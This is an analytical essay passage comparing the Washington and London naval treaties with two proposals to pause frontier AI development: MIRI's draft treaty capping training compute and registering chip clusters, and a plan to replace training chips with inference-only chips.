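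Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States instead of 10:6. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about 50% stronger than the defending one. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, and at 10:6 it would be 67% stronger. Japan accepted 10:6 in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought his country could not win an unlimited race and recognized that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. As in the two-developer game, mutual restraint was better for Japan than mutual racing, even on unequal terms.

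### The race moves to smaller ships

Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and have guns of up to 8 inches, and a country could build as many of them as it liked. Hughes had wanted to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. Britain objected that it needed cruisers to protect trade routes around the world, however many its rivals had. France made a similar argument. It had claimed 350,000 tons of capital ships, and when its prime minister, Aristide Briand, accepted half of that, he had his delegates oppose any limit on smaller ships. The negotiators therefore left the number of smaller ships unlimited partly to reach agreement. This also seemed harmless, because most navies had more small ships left over from the war than they needed.

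The 10,000-ton limit soon became the standard size for cruisers, and navies competed to build these "treaty cruisers" and long-range submarines. According to the publisher's summary of Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used these classes to make up for their smaller battleship fleets. Aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards the totals either, and in 1929 Japan began building the *Ryūjō*, designed at about 8,000 tons.

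The United States, Britain and Japan tried to close the gap at Geneva in 1927 and failed, largely because Britain wanted many light cruisers while the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones. They succeeded at London in 1930. The text of the London Treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extends the holiday on battleships to the end of 1936, counts carriers of any size, and sets these totals:

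| Class (tons) | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| All four classes | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

France and Italy stayed outside these totals, mainly because France would not accept equality with Italy. This left Britain exposed to two neighbours with no limits on their smaller ships. The treaty therefore included an "escalator clause", which let any of the three countries exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion. Hall finds that Britain held back from using the clause as the French and Italian fleets grew because it feared upsetting the balance with the United States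 and Japan.

Designers soon found new gaps in the treaty. It limited the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so Japan and then the United States built very large cruisers with fifteen smaller guns each. It exempted warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan put so many weapons on torpedo boats of about that size that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

Some of the new limits were also higher than the existing fleets. According to Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference*, the United States then started building cruisers to reach its allowance. Japan filled its allowances sooner, and for several years it had more cruisers than the United States, whose allowance was over 50% larger.

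Limiting one class of ship sent money and design effort into the closest substitute, which was sometimes as dangerous or more so. The Washington Treaty let each country turn two capital ships due for scrapping into large aircraft carriers. The United States and Japan both did so, and in the Pacific war carriers mattered far more than battleships. The treaty's limit on total carrier tonnage did little to prevent this shift, because it was far above what any navy had when the treaty was signed in 1922, and the US Navy had not yet commissioned its first carrier.

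### Compliance without inspectors

Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Governments told each other when they started and finished each ship that counted toward the limits, along with its displacement (its weight under a standard definition) and main dimensions. The London Treaty gave them one month to report these details for smaller ships. A government had six months to remove the guns, ammunition and other essential equipment from a ship marked for scrapping in 1922, and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

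Hall explains that this seemed enough because warships were hard to hide, slow to build and difficult to convert to or from other uses, and there were few naval powers to watch. A battleship took about three years to build, so a country that discovered a secret one would have had time to respond. Naval attachés, newspapers and spies could do much of the checking.

Hall also says that a ship was easy to measure, but its weight was harder to measure than its length or guns. Japan declared its *Nachi* and *Atago* cruiser classes at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. When the British Admiralty's chief designer saw the figures for a later Japanese class, he is said to have remarked that the Japanese were either building their ships out of cardboard or lying. Italy's *Gorizia* was also well over the limit, as British staff learned in 1936 when an accident forced it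 into the dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. The Americans stretched the rules more openly. They built two carriers of about 36,000 tons by taking the 33,000-ton limit and adding a 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection that was meant for existing ships.

The other governments did little about these breaches. The treaties had no penalties and no court, so governments could only protest, call a conference or leave. Leaving over a few thousand tons of excess cruiser weight would have ended the limits on battleships, and Britain and the United States had more to lose from that than from the breaches. A limit without graded penalties tends to leave small breaches unpunished, because the only serious response is to abandon the limit.

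### Why Japan gave notice

The 10:6 ratio was a compromise between governments, but many Japanese officers and nationalists saw it as an official ranking that placed Japan below Britain and the United States. The 1930 London Treaty gave Japan much better numbers. Its total for smaller ships was 69.75% of the American total, about 1,300 tons short of the 70% its navy wanted. The shortfall was less than the weight of a single destroyer. Japan's heavy cruiser allowance was only 60% of the American one, but the Americans agreed to delay their last three, so until 1936 Japan's allowance was about 72% of what the United States planned to have.

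The agreement still caused a constitutional crisis in Japan. The navy, the army and nationalist politicians united against it, and the government had to promise the navy more money to get it to accept the agreement. Hall calls the ratio a disastrous mistake, because it humiliated the Japanese leaders who favoured cooperation without giving Britain and the United States superiority near Japan. If the Americans had split their capital ships evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, they would have had 262,500 tons in the Pacific against Japan's 315,000. But the ratio was only one cause of the break. The Depression strengthened the nationalists, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 set it against the other powers over matters that had little to do with ships.

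In 1934 Japan asked to replace the ratios with a common upper limit for all three navies. Saito, its ambassador in Washington, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had invited the other powers to end the Washington Treaty jointly and that all had refused. Japan therefore gave notice alone, on 29 December 1934. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* that countries were entitled to equal security, which did not mean equal armaments when their defensive needs differed. Both positions were reasonable, since Japan had no prospect of equal status under the ratio, while a common limit would have given it control of the western Pacific because the other two navies had to spread their fleets over several oceans. Japan's admirals were delighted and radioed the news to their squadrons and bases, according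 to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

The Washington Treaty would continue after 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date, 31 December 1936, when the London limits also expired. Everyone knew this date years in advance and could prepare for it while obeying the rules. Japan's naval programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, and in late 1934 its navy began to design the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Britain also prepared, and began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937.

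A final conference failed to preserve the limits on total fleet size. Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they expected to win any race that followed. The United States, Britain and France then agreed to limit only the size and guns of individual ships. They capped battleship guns at 14 inches, but the cap would rise to 16 if any member of the Washington Treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused in March 1937, and in February 1938 it also refused to reveal its building plans, according to a catalogue of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trial held by Cultural Japan.

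### Who gained, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Hall, writing in 1982, considered the Washington Treaty the only arms agreement that had led to a major reduction in weapons already in service. He also credits the system with slowing changes in ship design and preventing a contest between Britain and the United States, which some naval officers on both sides thought might end in war. Britain gave up its naval supremacy without a fight, and Japan became almost unchallengeable in its own waters. The limits worked best between rivals that did not expect to fight each other. They were much less successful once one member was preparing for conquest and Germany, which was outside the system for most of the period, was rearming.

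Races between AI companies in one country may resemble the Anglo-American case, whereas the race between the United States and China is more like the Pacific one. The members of the Washington Treaty had been allies three years before they signed it, and other countries' navies were negligible at the time. AI developers could also move into uncapped activities, such as improving algorithms.

The naval treaties offer little evidence about whether AI limits could work without inspectors. A battleship under construction occupied a shipyard for years and could do only one job. A training run uses chips that may have been serving ordinary customers the day before, and a run near today's record size could take a few months. Satellites can find the data centre but cannot show what it is computing. Private companies own most of the chips, so governments would have to check on businesses as well as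 on each other.

Small breaches were also less dangerous under the naval treaties than they could be under limits on AI. An extra 3,000 tons made a cruiser stronger, but it did not help Japan design the next one. With recursive self-improvement, a developer that secretly broke the limits could use the resulting AI to build the next one faster, and the other developers would have much less time to respond than the naval powers did.

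## A draft treaty that caps training compute for everyone

A draft treaty on AI, published in November 2025, would ban training runs larger than about one five-hundredth of the largest on public record. This cap is much further below what its members can already do than the Washington Treaty's limits were, even though those limits made navies scrap ships they already had. The cap would apply to every government, company and joint project, whereas a treaty that Andrea Miotti proposed in 2023 would exempt one international project.

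*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty has fifteen articles, which MIRI condensed in its *Summary* in May 2026. The halt it proposes would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making an AI's goals fit human interests. The drafters think this could take decades. They list a cautious AI project under global monitoring among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, so a single project might eventually follow the cap.

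The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is close to independent estimates of China's lag. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would normally be denied them, which would give governments a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could agree to follow the rules without being a formal party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

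### What the draft bans

The draft sorts training runs by their total compute.

| Kind of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much. The drafters set the cap low because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin for algorithmic progress.

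The last row covers post-training, the further training of a model after its first and largest stage. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and anyone can download some of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they hope to prevent large improvements to them. They therefore count any new training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, which has a lower limit.

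A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report its training code, its data and the expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. An international technical body would monitor the run and could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

The technical body could also let specific activities, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, exceed the cap under supervision. Any other training run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developer intended. The 1946 plan used the same kind of simple test for uranium mines.

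### Why the cluster limit is sixteen chips

A cap works only if developers cannot exceed it in secret. The draft therefore requires members to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and house it in a monitored facility. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

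The limit is based on how long a secret run would take. Sixteen H100s, each running at half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, an unregistered cluster would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks. It would take 100 times as long, or about four years, to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The drafters give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the calculation above. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a run in that format reaches the cap sooner. The table uses these shorter times and includes the drafters' target dates for registering clusters of each size.

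| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

With a limit of 1,000 chips, a developer could secretly finish a banned run in 12 days, compared with about four months under a limit of 100. The plan's target dates roughly match these times, since inspectors would find a 1,000-chip cluster by day 10, just before it could finish. The targets are too slow for larger clusters within each band. A hidden cluster of 9,000 chips could finish in about 31 hours, but the plan allows ten days to find it. The plan also fits poorly with the treaty text, which gives members only 120 days to register every cluster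 above 16 chips.

A lower limit would be harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them uses as much power as a small city, and its buildings and transmission lines are visible in satellite images, while a cluster of 16 uses no more power than a short street of houses. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect agencies to have real difficulty below 100. To find small clusters, police and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and undercover purchases.

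Owners might try to split a large cluster into small ones. Under the draft, chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place, work together on one job, or have links above 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. The treaty would also ban research into training one model across many separate sites.

The cluster limit does much more to enforce the ban on new models than the ban on large-scale post-training. Sixteen H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about five months with 16-bit numbers, and in half that time with 8-bit numbers. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore download an open model and exceed the limit within half a year.

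Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Inspectors would also have to check what registered chips were doing. They could use cameras, power measurements and records of each job, and rerun some jobs to check that the records were accurate. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so slow cables could limit a data centre to running existing models. If inspectors could not rule out banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

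### How better methods weaken the cap

Even with perfect enforcement, the cap would become less strict as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by r each year. After t years, a run at the cap would match the capability of one that used r^t times as much compute under the old methods. The largest publicly known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap. A run at the cap would therefore match it when r^t = 500, or t = log 500 / log r.

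The same formula shows when an unmonitored training run of 10²² FLOP would match the record run, which used 50,000 times as much compute, and when one H100 could do work that now takes sixteen.

| Yearly gain (r) | Run at the cap matches the record | Unmonitored run matches the record | One H100 replaces sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 years | 9.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 3.5 years | 6.0 years | 1.5 years |
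| 16 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 0.7 years |

All four rates come from published estimates. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. They started with a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and amount of training data. They modeled better methods as increasing each quantity by a fixed percentage a year, then estimated those percentages from the performance of real models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two quantities, and by this measure the compute needed for the same performance fell to about a third each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

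Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a newer estimate of sixfold a year, from a December 2025 paper also led by Ho. The estimate includes some gains from post-training, and the plausible range across model families is 2 to 50. Other methods in the same paper gave about 10 and 20.

The two highest rates, 16 and 60, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the treaty. He chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly that compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly 60-fold.

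The higher figure depends heavily on one score. Results for individual scores range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the 30,000 comes from models released within seven months of one another. Leaving out that score reduces the weighted average from almost 60 to about 25. A commenter on the full version of the post, on the forum LessWrong, argued that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The commenter also suspected that two unusually inefficient models had driven the results, but withdrew the point when Scher removed both and still got 16 and 44. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

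These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly later developers match a capability that someone else has reached. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of stronger models. They may also gain from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out of their 2024 study.

Under the treaty, the catch-up rates are probably the better guide to how soon a training run at the cap could match today's best models, because those models would still be running and developers could learn from their outputs unless the treaty's list of approved methods prevented it. Progress would probably slow beyond today's level, because there would be no stronger model to copy.

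The cap might also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI describes experiments where the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements help mainly in large runs, a ban on large runs would remove part of their benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap. The post's author thinks much of the recent progress came from better data, which a compute cap would do less to prevent. His best guess is a tenfold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match today's record in 2.7 years.

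Governments could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but then they would have to lower the cluster limit too. Even at the slowest rate in the table, one H100 could do the work of sixteen after two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor machines in people's homes. The drafters doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong.

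### Restricting research

The drafters therefore propose to slow algorithmic progress by law, even though they call restrictions on research normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden advances as well as gradual improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is close to two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. A similar advance could weaken the cap with almost no warning. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs little compute, and controlling chips would then achieve little.

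The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and new ways to manufacture them, since both could make a secret data centre easier to build or hide. Developers could still improve AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. Officials at the technical body would decide which restricted research could be done under supervision and which would be banned. Members would have to stop people in their countries from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

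Officials would have to watch AI researchers as well as computing hardware. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had done restricted work, monitor their employment, and place auditors in organisations that seemed likely to break the rules. Each government would also need an agency to advise researchers and punish violations. People who reported secret projects could receive asylum abroad.

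Each part of this has a precedent. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a 1951 law lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing their inventions. Starting in 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues suggest similar payments because a treaty would put many AI researchers out of work.

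These measures would probably work best on companies and universities. Their researchers want to publish, earn a salary and obey the law, and large projects are hard to hide. The drafters admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. This is a serious weakness, because the improvement inspectors most need to find may be the easiest to hide. The 1946 consultants had a similar worry about unfamiliar factories. The technical body could partly address this weakness by testing models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether they were improving faster than expected.

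The boundary would also be hard to draw. If better data accounts for much of the progress, as Epoch's author suspects, officials would have to supervise the people who select and produce training data as well as those who invent new algorithms. A technique developed for a medical model might improve a general one. Officials would decide such cases and would have strong reasons to be cautious, because they would usually be blamed more for a mistaken approval than for a mistaken refusal.

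Existing AI models, which the treaty would let people keep running, might also do forbidden research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that these models did not clearly seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. METR's 2026 evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its models suggests that this may no longer be true. If so, inspectors would have to check what people ask AI models to do, as well as whether chips are training new ones. The drafters say this would be far more intrusive, and they are unsure how well it could work.

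### Who would decide, and what would follow a breach

An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could admit others, but the draft gives no one else a right to join. The Council would act only by consensus and could veto any decision of the technical body. The head of the technical body could tighten the FLOP limits, the cluster limit or the research rules in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

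Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could amend the treaty, without a vote by anyone else. A Brazilian university would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a moderately sized model. The technical body would also give those two governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects the power the two countries already have and that a small Council can decide quickly. Governments that see AI as a way to end their dependence on both countries may find this hard to accept.

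If one government suspected another of cheating, it would ask for an explanation. The other would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. Any member could also ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council approved, the host would have to allow the inspection within 24 hours of the decision. The Council could respond to a breach with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips or a call for sanctions.

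The Council's consensus rule weakens these procedures in the case that matters most, because the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Baruch tried to rule out such a veto in 1946. A veto makes it easier for the two powers to sign, but each must then rely mostly on its own intelligence agencies to detect violations by the other.

The treaty would also allow a member to act alone if it had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence. The member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. These rules would also apply to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed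 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the air strikes on Iran in 2025.

The threat of bombing its data centres would frighten a small country, but it is much less believable between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and a government whose data centres had just been bombed might ignore its promise not to retaliate. The draft has graded penalties, which the naval treaties lacked, but the strongest would be most dangerous to use against the two countries most able to break the rules.

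A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters want to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to comply, so this rule also depends on how the other members would respond if it refused.

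Countries would still compete over who could break out of the treaty fastest. At the drafters' assumed speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run as large as today's record in about two months, so a government that expelled inspectors might have a far more powerful model before sanctions had any effect. The drafters estimate that destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they hope good monitoring and a willingness to act would be enough. The draft also lets the Council limit chip production, which would slow the growth of this danger.

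Companies could still compete to get more out of their existing models, for example through better prompts, which involve no training. While it held, the cap would protect the developers of today's strongest models from new rivals of the same size, but it would also stop them from building the larger models on which they have staked billions of dollars.

### Objections to a long halt

Scher and colleagues raise the objection that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, since it would centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They would also limit officials' powers by law and share control between countries. Their reply is a good one if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. If it is far away, the treaty would create a large surveillance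 system to prevent a danger that might not arrive for decades, and the two governments in charge might be reluctant to dismantle it.

A shorter pause would be less burdensome. The drafters accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that researchers can be sure of solving alignment in that time. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of this work. The drafters answer that an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, while a stronger one might not be trustworthy. They present this as a reason not to be confident in the companies' plan, rather than as proof that it would fail, and they are persuasive on that point.

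Others would rather build defences as new dangers appear, as people do with most technologies. Scher and colleagues expect some attacks to remain cheaper than any defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. They add that attackers may have a temporary advantage even where defence can eventually win. This weakens the case for relying on defences alone, though it does not show that a ban on large training runs is the only answer.

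The drafters think that waiting until the danger is clearer would make a treaty much harder to enforce. Nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce a dangerous model, and once such a model exists, controlling training is no longer enough. Waiting also lets chips spread to more places and gives governments more time to build secret data centres.

The same argument counts against the drafters' route to a treaty. They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, so they propose starting with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, then negotiating binding limits. But they claimed the treaty would be technically sufficient only if adopted immediately in 2025. If better methods continue to cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by even a factor of three each year, the proposed cap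 would be about 240 times weaker after a five-year negotiation.

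## A pause built into AI chips

The draft treaty would leave the world's AI chips in place, so inspectors would have to watch them for as long as the treaty lasted. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" instead. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models (the most capable models of the day), and chips that can only run approved models would gradually replace the existing ones.

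The paper's authors include the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at the University of California, Berkeley. The three summarised the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. They conclude that a global pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more, but leave governments to decide whether it is desirable.

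### From training chips to inference chips

When a chip runs a model, which is called inference, it calculates an output from the user's input and the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. In training, the chips also work backwards from the model's errors to find how each weight should change, and then store the new weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips must keep sharing these changes over very fast connections.

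The plan would begin by halting production of chips that can train AI models efficiently, such as the Nvidia chips in today's largest data centres. Manufacturers would instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. In one version, the circuit contains the weights of a single approved model, so nobody can change them. Such chips already exist, but they are not very attractive to buyers because newer models soon surpass the one inside. If nobody could train a successor, a chip tied to one model would be useful for much longer.

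As inference-only chips became available, owners would retire their training chips. Until then, governments would register the old chips and check that they were only running models. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian said the tools for checking this were still in development and would probably take some time to become reliable.

Retiring the old chips addresses a problem with any pause that lets computing capacity grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the more compute countries accumulate while obeying a pause, the sooner a secret programme could reach the frontier. If a country's stock of chips doubled every year for five years, secretly using 2% of it at the end would provide as much compute as using 64% at the start.

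### Why a few suppliers could enforce it

Very few companies can supply what an advanced chip factory needs. The best AI chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, puts the price of a machine at $200 million and says the Dutch government requires export permits. It also says the machines have remote switches that could disable them, mainly in case someone invades Taiwan.

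China refines most of the world's rare earths, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places. China could obstruct Western chipmaking by withholding rare earths, just as Western governments could withhold lithography machines from China. The United States had no such dependence on the Soviet Union when it proposed the Baruch Plan. Withholding rare earths would also do damage far beyond AI, because many other industries need them.

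The weak point is that an EUV machine can print either kind of chip. A factory making inference-only chips could return to making training chips by changing the patterns it prints, and the old designs would still exist. A silicon wafer takes roughly three months or more to pass through an advanced factory, so a government that took over a factory might have new training chips within half a year. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that governments would have to monitor factories strictly. The 1946 consultants rejected a similar arrangement because nations would own plants they could switch to making bombs.

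*AI Breakout Time* suggests designing a pause around the time a government would need to build a forbidden AI after abandoning the agreement. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same measure and aimed for about a year. Under the MIRI draft, which allows training chips to remain, that time could be a few months. Without those chips, governments would first have to make and install new ones, which would probably extend the time to a year or more. The MIRI drafters estimate a decade or more for a world that had destroyed its AI chips, but that estimate would probably not apply while factories were still making inference-only chips.

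### What a secret programme would need

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. According to Eichengreen and colleagues, training a model on a significantly larger scale would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to pretend the whole time that these chips were serving customers. Fithian also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

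The three acknowledge that the expected length of the pause depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose a secret programme wants to use ten times Astra's training compute. Astra used 100,000 chips for five months, or 500,000 chip-months, so the programme needs 5 million. If it can run 5,000 hidden chips for a year, it has only 60,000 chip-months, and training methods must first become 83 times as efficient. The table shows how long this would take if efficiency tripled each year, the slowest published rate considered for the MIRI treaty. It also shows how slow progress would have to be for the pause to last ten years.

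| Hidden chips, running for a year | Efficiency gain needed | Wait at threefold a year | Yearly gain that makes the wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8-fold | 1.9 years | 1.24-fold |
| 5,000 | 83-fold | 4.0 years | 1.56-fold |
| 500 | 833-fold | 6.1 years | 1.96-fold |

A decade is therefore plausible only if the pause itself greatly slows research. It might, since most researchers would lose the chips they need to test ideas at large scale. But Eichengreen and colleagues' article proposes no restrictions on research like those in the MIRI draft, and researchers could use approved models to look for better methods.

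The number of hidden chips matters too. Fithian argues that AI chips leave long paper trails, partly because American businesses save a lot of tax by declaring them. Tax records would be much less useful for finding smuggled chips. If smugglers had brought 100,000 chips into a country and a census missed 5% of them, 5,000 would stay hidden, the number in the middle row of the table.

Governments would need to collect and destroy old chips, perhaps by buying them, because waiting for them to fail would not be enough. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, but that period depends partly on when newer equipment will make them uneconomic. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 35% would still work after ten years. Honest owners would have a reason to replace theirs earlier, because inference-only chips should run approved models more efficiently,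 but cheats would keep theirs.

### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, consists largely of running a model. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Only adjusting the weights requires training chips. If producing the attempts took 80% of the compute, a developer could do that work on inference-only chips and need only a fifth as many training chips.

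Chips with fixed weights would make reinforcement learning difficult. They could only run the original model, so after the first few adjustments the developer would be learning from an outdated version's attempts. The developer could still train another model on the best of those attempts, as in distillation. A chip that loads its weights from memory would be much more useful to a cheat, because it could run every new version unless a lock restricted it to approved ones. Manufacturers might also want to allow small adjustable additions to a fixed model, since customers like to adapt models to their own work, and reinforcement learning can improve those additions too.

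People could also make an approved model more capable without changing its weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several methods, including sampling many answers, giving the model more time to reason, and connecting it to software that lets it carry out long tasks. These methods can bring a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to frontier-level performance, and they would cost less if inference became cheaper.

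*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate powers that governments may need. Holliday says that inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through training new models, whether by people or AI systems. These chips would not prevent approved models from finding better algorithms or carrying out cyberattacks.

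### A chipmaker outside the agreement

Fithian and Holliday designed their plan for a case where the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. They think an American pause might encourage China to join. They say that if either country were determined to keep building, other governments could slow it down a lot but would find it much harder to make it pause.

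China is the most important case because it already makes AI chips with older lithography machines. Fithian says its chip industry still needs foreign components. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. Press reports in late 2025 described a Chinese prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A ten-year pause would give China, or any other outsider with enough money and engineers, time to replace its foreign suppliers. Enforcement through the supply chain would therefore work better at the start of the pause than at the end.

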